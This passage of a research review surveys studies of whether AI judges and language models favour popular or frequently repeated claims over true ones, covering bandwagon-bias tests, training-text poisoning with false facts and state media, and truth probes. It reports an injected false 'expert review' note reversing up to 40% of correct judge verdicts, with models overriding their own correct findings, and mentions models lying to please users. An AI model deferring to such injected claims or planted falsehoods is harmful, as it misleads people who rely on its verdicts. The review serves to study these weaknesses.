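In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu found that the original rule was about one point less accurate than a majority vote when four models judged 871 code-review items, although it gave better estimates of how likely each verdict was to be right. Goel had found a larger benefit earlier, in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), which adapted the idea to the probabilities inside GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 and improved their accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage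 points. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, so discounting popularity should help most there.

### Telling a judge what the majority thinks

A model that can identify what is popular may still be swayed by it. The simplest test is to add a claim that most people favour a text, while leaving the text itself unchanged. Researchers call the resulting error *bandwagon bias*.

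Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, had five models choose the better of two chat answers from four preference datasets. They then added a statement that most people favoured the worse answer. They did the same with multiple-choice questions on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, where the supposed majority backed a wrong option. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B, reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 can be compared with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B with Llama 3.3, the model it was built from. The last two columns of the table are averages in percentage points.

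| Judge | Accuracy on one preference set, before and after | Change on four preference sets | Change on four factual subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% to 65% | −7.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% to 19% | −36.5 | +0.5 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | 73% to 29% | −27.8 | −3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% to 25% | −32.5 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73% to 37% | −20.5 | −2.3 |

Llama 3.3's accuracy of 19% means that it chose the supposed majority's favourite in 81% of pairs, since there were only two answers to choose from. GPT-4o was swayed much less. Its 11-point fall may be partly noise, because its accuracy on the same collection, with nothing added, was 66% in another of the study's experiments. The falls of 36 to 56 points are too large to explain as noise.

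Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable, but most of their own results show the opposite. On the preference sets, the reasoning model's accuracy fell less than its counterpart's in seven of eight comparisons. The factual results for the two reasoning models are less certain because the published figures for history and psychology are identical, probably by mistake.

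A small model in another study also kept its verdicts more often when it reasoned first. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) told Qwen 3 4B that 90% of people believed one of two answers was better. The model kept its original verdict in 86.6% of cases without reasoning and 91.8% with it. When given an irrelevant sentence instead, saying that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter, it kept its verdict in 89.2% of cases without reasoning and 93.8% with it. The claim about the majority therefore changed only about two or three more verdicts per hundred than the irrelevant sentence did. Without such a comparison, researchers can mistake general instability for deference to the majority.

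Majority claims had even less effect on the marking of mathematics. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six collections. They added sentences such as "Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution" and had models score the solutions from 0 to 5. In the main experiment, with four judge models, this raised the average score in 11 of 24 combinations of judge and collection, about as many as would rise by chance if the claim had no effect. The paper's figure of a 1.41% increase is an average over only those 11 cases. By contrast, a sentence that stressed the effort behind the solution and asked for a fair assessment raised the average score in 23 of the 24 cases.

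It probably matters that a judge can check a mathematics solution, whereas choosing the better of two chat answers is often a matter of taste. Arguments fall somewhere between the two, since a judge can check an inference but may have to rely on an impression of how much support the reasons give. The source of the claim may matter too. Hwang and colleagues put it inside the solution, where it reads like the author's boast, which a judge has good reason to distrust.

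### Newer judges and a false expert

More recent models can still be swayed by what others supposedly think. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict. Across five datasets, this reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

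In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent anyway. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models investigated, wrote down the correct conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note. The models also reversed more verdicts when they had investigated for longer, though the correlation was weak and may only reflect that harder cases take more work.

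Brown and colleagues then varied the note, using Sonnet 4.6. Confident wording had more effect than hedged wording, and a claim attributed to a domain expert had more effect than one attributed to another AI judge. Naming a source without making a claim had about as much effect as an irrelevant sentence of the same length. So the judge was responding to what the supposed expert asserted and not just to an extra sentence.

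We can't infer from these results how the same models would respond to a majority, because the two kinds of claim can have very different effects. Wang and colleagues also tested claims of expert support for wrong answers. On the factual questions, expert claims lowered average accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points, depending on the subject, compared with 0 to 4 points for majority claims. On the preference sets, majority claims lowered average accuracy by 17 to 38 points, while expert claims lowered it by at most 1 point and sometimes raised it.

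### When following a majority is a mistake

That pattern makes some sense if the judges were treating the claims as evidence, because experts are more reliable than the public on chemistry but less reliable on what the public prefers. Wang and colleagues describe the preference sets as human-labelled, so the "correct" answer is the one a person chose. A judge that accepts a claim that most people prefer the other answer therefore has a strong reason to change its prediction, but it is wrong to accept that claim without support.

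Deferring to a majority can be sensible even when the judge is fairly good. Suppose that a judge is right about 75% of the time on its own, that the majority is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree about which of two answers is correct, the probability that the majority is right is

$$\frac{0.25\times 0.9}{0.25\times 0.9+0.75\times 0.1}=0.75.$$

The judge should then follow the majority. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the supposed majority was always wrong, so following it could only lower accuracy. A fairer test would include both true and false majority claims and tell the judge how reliable they are.

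The case for deference also depends on how accurate the judge is compared with the group. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most common answer among five models was right about 78% of the time. The average model was right about 66% of the time and the best about 85%, so adopting the group's answer would help the average model but hurt the best one.

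Agreement is strongest as evidence when wrong answers are unlikely to match. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of different models chose among candidate solutions to reasoning problems based on how much the models agreed. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method was 20 percentage points more accurate than taking the most frequent answer from the model that had written the candidates. These problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that make independent errors will rarely give the same one, whereas any two models that get a yes-or-no question wrong must agree.

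A majority vote can also count the same information many times. Prelec and colleagues showed art professionals pictures of artworks and asked what price range each belonged in. Most knew that expensive works are rare, which is a good reason to guess low when unsure, but when everyone votes on that basis, the vote counts the same knowledge once for each person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying it was worth more than $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Similarly, an argument's critics could all be repeating one objection they had read in the same place.

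These cases are all about finding a correct answer. Judging an argument's merit is a different task, and whether testimony is relevant depends on what it is about. If 90% of people oppose the death penalty, that may be some evidence that it is wrong, but a judge can't infer from that whether the jury argument is good, because a poor argument can have a true conclusion. If researchers who have studied the costs agree that executions are more expensive than imprisonment, that is evidence against a premise of the cost argument, and a judge that can't check the figures should rate the argument lower. If most logicians who have examined an inference call it valid, an uncertain judge should become more confident that it is.

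Even then, the testimony changes only the judge's estimate. The argument was just as good before anyone endorsed it, and adding "most people agree" to its text doesn't improve its reasons. Cooper and colleagues' rule against appeals to authority follows the same principle. Keeping the judge's rating independent is also useful in practice, because people usually ask for a second opinion to learn something they didn't get from the first, and a judge that copies the majority can't provide that.

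A judge that ignores announced majorities could still favour popular arguments. The experiments changed a sentence in the prompt, but a model also learns what is popular from its training text, and this can affect its judgements without anyone mentioning popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models favour better-known names in multiple-choice questions. Across 22 models, the probability a model gave to a name had an average correlation of 0.70 with the name's Wikipedia page views. A judge could ignore "93% of people agree" and still score the innocence argument above an equally good but rarer one because the innocence argument appeared more often in its training text.

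## What happens when the frequency of a claim in training text is known

Some researchers have changed a model's training text, rather than telling a judge model in its prompt what most people think. They decide how often a claim appears, train a model on that text, and test which claims the model endorses. If two copies of a model differ only in how often a claim appeared in their training text, any gap in their answers must come from that difference or from chance variation between training runs. Studies of finished judge models give less direct evidence of cause, because common claims differ from rare ones in many other ways.

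Training is expensive, so these experiments use small models or brief extra training. Other researchers count how often a claim appears in a public training corpus and compare the count with the outputs of models trained on that corpus. This is cheaper, but it gives only a correlation.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included each of 5,000 mathematics problems twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation.

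The two versions of the text differed only in the kind of error. In one, each wrong solution contained a random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, which makes the errors *coherent*. To give an invented example, the rule might leave the exponent unchanged when differentiating, so that $x^3$ becomes $3x^3$ instead of $3x^2$.

The obvious test is whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. But this test is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose that an error could take 12 forms, about the average here, and that a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for correct solutions as a group. Krestnikov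 therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text has a share of exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Coherent errors: share of the correct solution |
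|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave correct solutions nine percentage points more often than their frequency would predict. With coherent errors, no model gave correct solutions more often than false ones. The share of correct solutions was slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

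Small models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in their training text, so the very low shares in the third column don't mean that the smallest models preferred wrong answers. On a related set of problems with no errors in the training text, the smallest model still gave correct solutions a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

The contrast held in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with coherent ones. Even these models are small by current standards, and none had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

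Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs, the models preferred the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they showed no tendency to favour true text over consistently altered text.

One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is unclear exactly which coherent errors go uncorrected.

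### Compression or predictability

The paper's title refers to the idea that led to these experiments, which is that training might favour whichever set of answers has the shortest description. Predicting text is closely related to compressing it. If a model gives the next token a probability of $p$, an efficient code can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model with a lower loss also gives a shorter code.

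Random errors take many bits to describe. If each problem has 12 equally likely errors, recording which one occurred takes $\log_2 12\approx 3.6$ bits, or about 18,000 bits for 5,000 problems. The correct solutions follow from a few rules, which the model needs to store only once. A false rule also needs storing only once, so the true rules should have no storage advantage over it.

This explanation fits the main results, but it also predicts that long false rules should do worse than short ones. Krestnikov tested rules that changed a product by an amount taken from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. In the largest model, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively, so the longer rules did no worse.

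An experiment in the first version of the paper seemed to support compression. When the wrong solutions followed two false rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of pairs instead of 47%. But its share of the probability hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. It won more pairs because the models divided the remaining probability between two wrong answers. The revised paper withdraws this evidence and keeps compression only as motivation.

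Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the same possible wrong answers but changed how they were chosen for the training text. When the choice depended on one digit in the problem, a pattern a model can learn, the correct solution's share fell to about 43–45%. When the choice was random, the share was 54.5–56.8%.

The models could still favour the correct solution, however. One with 474 million parameters preferred it by 65% to 35% over the specific wrong answer that followed from the false pattern. The lower share may partly reflect probability shifting from the correct solution to all the other wrong answers.

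### When the wrong answer is more common

Frequency strongly affected how often the model preferred coherent errors. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred it in 90%. A model that gave the false solution a probability of exactly 60% every time would prefer it in every pair, so these figures don't mean that the model exaggerated the frequencies. But they show how a model used as a judge, which has to choose one answer, could turn a modest majority in its training text into a nearly constant preference.

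The model gave random errors a smaller share than their frequency in the training text would predict. With four different random errors for every correct solution, frequency alone would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

The cost argument for the death penalty resembles a coherent error. People who make it usually rely on the same simple idea, that the state stops paying for a dead prisoner, so a model can predict the argument from the topic. If these results carry over, pretraining alone would not make the model less likely to produce the argument just because its premise is false. Pretraining would do more to suppress bad arguments that each go wrong in a different way, like the one about chaplains, even if together they outnumbered the good ones.

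The comparison is imperfect because the mathematics text contained no discussion of which solutions were wrong, while text about the death penalty includes cost studies and people who quote them. The false premise also conflicts with text about lawyers and appeals in the same model's training data. Krestnikov reports that adding a chain of verification raised the proportion of pairs in which the correct solution beat a coherent error, but didn't measure the correct solution's share in that experiment.

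The experiments also measured how likely the models were to write each solution, not how they would rate it. The two can differ greatly, as they did for the instruction-tuned Gemma model in White and Arase's grammar test. A judge model might likewise assign the cost argument a high probability and still give it a low rating.

### False claims in further training

Most models used as judges already know a great deal, so it matters whether repetition can override that knowledge. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters) on passages about 52 well-established facts. The passages imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum comments and academic prose. In a fixed fraction of the passages, a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal or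 "ball" for the object ice hockey players hit.

| Passages with the wrong answer | Wrong answers from the models afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically another 25% to 35% of the models' answers matched neither version. Of the rest, very roughly 10% gave the false version when 10% of the passages were false, and a little over 40% did when half were. The models' answers nearly matched the proportions in the new text. Their earlier knowledge gave the truth only a small advantage when the two versions were equally common.

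The exposure was much more concentrated than in ordinary training because the new text contained only passages about these facts. Increasing the number of false passages also reduced the number of true ones, so the experiment can't show whether the models responded to the number of false passages or to their share.

The models' preferences often stayed the same for a long time and then flipped quickly. When every passage was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Preferences changed more on concrete, well-known facts than on specialised ones, so appearing often in the original training text apparently didn't protect a fact from this change.

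Correct answers also became less common when the models were tested in Russian, so the models had learned more than a set of English phrases. But the Russian answers more often became unclear, while the English ones increasingly matched the false version.

Churina and colleagues also asked the models to justify their wrong answers. Early in training, the models gave fluent but false reasons, such as that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the justifications broke down into repetition and fragments, so the extra training had damaged more than the targeted facts. A model that has learned a false claim can therefore write an argument for it, but the study didn't test whether such a model would rate other people's arguments for the claim more highly.

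### Text that takes a political side

Political positions are closer to arguments than facts about helium are, because they often depend on how someone weighs several considerations. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the training of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, separately on three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news matched to those articles by topic and date, and a random sample of web documents. They then gave each resulting model the same kind of English-language chatbot training and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese.

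After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Because the state-controlled articles were matched for topic and date, the difference in effect between scripted and unscripted news can't come only from how often particular events appeared in the training text.

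One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and a model trained on 64,000 random web documents both answered that it is. A model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This experiment changed the frequency of both a position and particular wording. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences models most when it repeats its key ideas in consistent phrases. That would fit Krestnikov's finding about predictable errors, but it makes the effect of a common point hard to separate from the effect of a common phrase. The researchers also measured which side the answers favoured, not whether the model could still recognise a good argument for the other side.

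Scripted text is common in ordinary training data. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other sites had spread much of the text. A model could easily treat one institution's repetition as independent agreement among many writers, which would be much better evidence that a point has merit.

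### Counting disputed medical claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, counted claims in existing corpora instead of adding new text. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims and searched three public collections for documents that mentioned both terms in a claim, such as vaccines and autism. For each claim, they took up to 100 documents with the two terms close together and used GPT-4o to classify each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The table gives the share of supporting documents among those that supported or opposed the claim.

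| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Fluoridated water increases cancer risk | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Magnet therapy is effective for arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% |

The researchers estimated that about 46,000 documents in Dolma supported a link between vaccines and autism. The shares are rough because they are based on at most 100 documents per claim. The margin of error on the 31% is at least nine percentage points, not counting GPT-4o's mistakes.

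The researchers then tested four general-purpose models, all now out of date. When the models were asked whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of their answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the question assumed that the claim was true, as in "How do vaccines contain microchips?", only 54% denied it and 31% supported it. Two models gave technical explanations of the microchips, even though few of the training documents that took a side supported that claim. The wording of a question could lead a model to give a false answer that was rare in its training text.

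Three of the models, Alpaca, OLMo and Flan-T5, had public training text. None of them denied the claims about fluoride and magnets, which had the highest shares of support overall. You would expect this if frequency mattered, but the pattern across all 12 claims was weak. The rank correlation between the models' tendency to endorse a claim and its share of support was 0.28, and the correlation with the estimated number of supporting documents was −0.20. With only 12 claims, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so neither figure is good evidence of a relationship.

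The vaccine and autism claim is also a poor test of whether a model follows truth or frequency. Most of the documents that took a side opposed the claim, so a model could deny it for either reason. The claims about fluoride and magnets are more useful because most of the documents that took a side supported them, but two examples can't show how models behave in general. Those topics may also have attracted fewer clear rebuttals than vaccines have.

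Frequency was more strongly related to whether the models knew medical abbreviations. The more often an abbreviation appeared with its meaning in the training text, the more likely the models were to interpret it correctly, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72. Larger models did better on rare terms. On a set of 100 abbreviations, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 54% with 7 billion parameters to 71% with 65 billion. Similarly, a judge might score a rare argument poorly because the judge lacks the background to understand it, even if it has no preference for common arguments. If so, better models should make fewer such mistakes.

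### Comparing political opinion in models and corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a much stronger correlation for political views. They sampled documents from the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used a model to classify each document's stance on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. If 70 documents support a policy and 30 oppose it, the corpus has a score of (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4. They compared these scores with the models' answers to 239 policy statements, each asked in 72 versions.

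The average correlation was 0.88, but each correlation used only eight issues, so the estimates are imprecise. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. The four pretraining corpora also had very similar political stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so a model's answers would match the stances in a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as those in its own. The models may have picked up the balance of opinion in their training text, but Ceron and colleagues rightly call the result an association, not proof of cause.

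*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) made a similar comparison for issues from US Supreme Court cases, including the death penalty. According to Ceron and colleagues, it also found a strong correlation between political stances and training data.

Both comparisons are about which conclusions the text favours, which is closer to consensus than to how common an argument is. A corpus could contain mostly opposition to the death penalty and hardly any mention of juries. To measure how common the jury argument is, researchers would have to count its appearances, using searches that match the argument and not just the topic.

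### What sounds true and what is true

Frequency alone can't determine whether a model follows the truth, because a model's behaviour can change while the mix of training text stays the same. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus from different points in pretraining. The training text was in random order, so each stretch of training had about the same mix.

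In one test, the prompt contained claims labeled "True" or "False". All were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or that the Renaissance began in Japan. These examples fit two rules equally well, labeling claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The researchers then gave the model claims that the two rules would label differently. One was that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which is true but sounds false. Others were common misconceptions, which sound true.

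The models moved back and forth between the two rules during pretraining instead of steadily getting better at following the truth. Other tests in the study showed the same pattern. In one, the model saw arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a problem whose answer was not 4. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

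Wen and colleagues checked whether the swings were noise. The models' scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable over the same period, and a single extra training step hardly changed the results of the new tests. Averaging five saved copies reduced the swings but didn't remove them. They think that simple and more general ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which one the model uses.

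A claim that sounds false can still be common in training text. The fact about Mercury appears in many trivia lists, so a model may have read it many times. A wrong answer could mean that the model doesn't know the fact, or that it took "True" to mean "plausible". Probes of the model's internal activations might help to distinguish these possibilities.

The test suggests a risk in using worked examples with a judge model. If every good argument in the prompt is familiar and every bad one is unfamiliar, the examples are consistent with scoring either merit or familiarity. Adding a good rare argument and a weak common one would make the intended rule clearer.

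### Whether frequent words make a judge harder to correct

Training frequency might also affect how a judge responds to new information. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* had 13 models judge whether users' requests were safe, then added an explanation of a slang term, a local reference or a recent event. It tested whether the explanation's effect depended on how common the request's rarest word was in web text.

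The judges changed their verdicts less often when the rarest word was common. This supports the idea that frequent exposure makes judgments more rigid. A more favourable explanation is that the judges already understood the common words, so explaining them gave no reason to change a verdict. The explanations gave no consistent benefit on a multilingual set of requests, where most of the judges probably knew the terms already. They raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on 194 English requests that referred to slang or events from after July 2024.

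Familiar words with new meanings help separate rigidity from knowledge. An explanation changed the judges' verdicts 38% of the time when "LeBron" was a euphemism for masturbation, but never when "learn Chinese" was an insult to a basketball player. The words were common in both cases, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that word frequency is only a rough measure of what a judge knows.

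The judges adjusted too little when the researchers changed the definition of safety. On the multilingual requests, they changed about 5% of their verdicts when more than 15% should have changed. They adapted over twice as well when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2. The judges evidently relied on a fixed meaning of "safe", but the researchers didn't connect this result to word frequency.

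A comparable experiment with arguments would be to point out a flaw in each one and measure how much the judge lowers its score. If pointing out equally serious flaws lowered scores less for common arguments than for rare ones, and the judge hadn't already taken those flaws into account, that would be better evidence of rigidity.

### From facts to arguments

Most of these studies concern facts, calculations or short answers. Researchers can compare a model's answer about vaccines with medical evidence, but they have no equivalent standard for scoring an argument's merit. Even experts who accept all the premises of the jury argument against capital punishment may disagree about how much those premises support its conclusion.

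The studies are most relevant to whether a judge accepts an argument's premises. This matters for the cost argument, whose main flaw is a false premise. If repetition leads a model to treat the claim that executions save money as true, the model will probably overrate the argument even if the rest of its reasoning is sound. The difficult question in the jury argument is how much weight to give the risk that guilty people go free, and none of these experiments tested how frequency affects that kind of judgment.

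No published experiment seems to have varied how often an argument appears in training text and then tested how the model judges its merit. *MillStone* (2025) varied the number of arguments for each side of a controversial issue, with either equal numbers or a three-to-one ratio, but it put them in the prompt. Three different arguments may reasonably persuade a model more than one does, so this design can't show the effect of repeating the same argument in training.

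A direct experiment could start with pairs of little-known arguments for the same conclusion that experts consider equally good. Researchers would continue training two copies of an open model. One copy would be trained on many paraphrases of the first argument in each pair and a single statement of the second. The other copy would get the reverse. Both copies would then rate all the arguments. If each copy gave higher scores to the arguments repeated in its training, repetition would have to be the cause, because each argument would be common for one copy and rare for the other. Training two more copies on the same text with rebuttals added would show whether criticism cancels the advantage.

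## What probes of internal states can show

A judge model that overrates a common but weak argument may be unable to detect the weakness, or it may detect it and give a high rating anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone, so they would have to examine the numbers the model computes while it reads. Nobody seems to have done this for the quality of arguments, but many studies have done it for true and false statements.

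### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called *activations* or a *hidden state*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, researchers need texts with known labels. The simplest method is to average the activations of the texts that have a property, do the same for the texts that lack it, and subtract:

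$$\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}.$$

The result, θ, is a *direction* in the space of activations. The probe gives a new text with activations $h$ the probability

$$p=\sigma\big(\theta\cdot(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where μ is the average over all the labelled texts.

Suppose a very small model has only two numbers per token, and that good arguments average (4, 2) and weak ones (2, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, which is also (2, 1). With equal numbers of good and weak arguments, the overall average is (3, 1.5). A new argument with activations (4, 1) differs from that average by (1, −0.5). Its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, so the probe gives it an 82% probability of being good. Another common method, logistic regression, searches for the weights that best separate the labelled texts.

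A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple type of network by showing that a later layer can erase a difference that an earlier layer contains. In the two-number example, the next layer might multiply the second number by zero. A probe that relied on that number would still work, even though the number didn't affect the answer. To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers *steer* the model by adding the direction to its activations or subtracting it, then check whether the answer changes.

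### Telling truth from likelihood

A probe trained on true and false statements might detect only how likely the text is, since true statements are often more predictable. Marks and Tegmark tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using Llama 2 models and short factual statements. In some of their datasets, the true statements were less likely than the false ones.

| Statements | Example of a true statement | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
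|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Paris is in France | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | The city of Paris is not in Japan | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "carne" means "meat" | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" | −0.89 |

The correlations are negative for negated statements because the model expects "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in".

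Marks and Tegmark also made a control dataset of 10,000 non-factual texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were accurate on the statements about Spanish words, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on datasets where the two conflict. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better. A probe that followed likelihood would get most of the negated statements about Spanish words wrong. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the mean-difference probe classified 96% of them correctly with the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

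*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reused the true and false statements to check whether wording alone could explain such results. A classifier given only the words, not the model's activations, was right 50% of the time on the same transfer test, no better than guessing.

Steering distinguished truth from likelihood less clearly. Marks and Tegmark used a scale on which 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction from cities and their negations scored 0.85. The direction from the likely and unlikely texts scored 0.70, although it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because they steered on the Spanish words, where truth and likelihood are correlated. Researchers studying arguments should therefore steer on a set in which merit and prevalence are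 unrelated.

The control dataset varied predictability but not how many people believe a claim. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial facts, and they acknowledge that their probes can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

A later study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), reused their data and applied the probes to falsehoods that people once believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Sturgeon and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, the once-believed falsehoods scored 0.43, and fine-tuning accounted for only about 0.05 of that. So the probe seems to score these claims well above ordinary falsehoods, perhaps because much of the text that mentions them presents them as true. But old scientific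 claims also differ from statements about cities in subject and difficulty, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear.

### How a truth direction can emerge from frequency

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a toy model to show why training on text might produce a truth direction. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital city of France" and "Paris", then "Churchill's nationality" and "British". In 99% of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random.

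A model that detects a wrong attribute at the start of an example can lower its loss by becoming less confident about the usual attribute at the end. With very many possible attributes, this lowers loss by about 0.08 bits per example when 99% of examples are correct, and by one bit when half are. Even the smaller reduction was enough for the model to learn to do this. It memorised the usual attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, and at around 7,500 batches a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false examples. The model distinguished them by comparing the attribute it predicted with the one it received, and the two largely cancelled out when they matched.

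In this toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject. A model can therefore develop what looks like a truth direction from frequency alone, and that direction would classify a common enough falsehood as true. If a merit direction formed the same way, it might mark whether an argument is the one the model would predict for that conclusion.

Real training text contains corrections, logical connections and rebuttals that the toy examples lacked, and Ravfogel and colleagues say the route they describe to a truth direction is probably not the only one. But they found signs of this route in real text and a real model. In news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. In Llama 3 8B, a probe was over 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about which languages people speak.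 Putting false sentences before a statement made the model less likely to complete it correctly, and steering along the truth direction partly counteracted this.

### Probes that fail on new material

A probe can be accurate on one dataset and nearly useless on another. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the internal states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A logistic regression probe was right 82% of the time on held-out questions from that set but only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave the right result about 63% of the time on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets. When the researchers trained probes on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on new kinds of task rose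 to about 70%. The variety of the datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each.

Other work has found similar limits. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for errors generalise only between tasks that need the same skill. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. They did poorly when a model lied to please a user, and also when it was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, in which case the user expected a false statement. A probe trained on all the types together did about as well as the best specialised ones, so a more general direction seems to exist. But ordinary training data, in which the truthful answer is usually also the expected one, may not be enough to find it.

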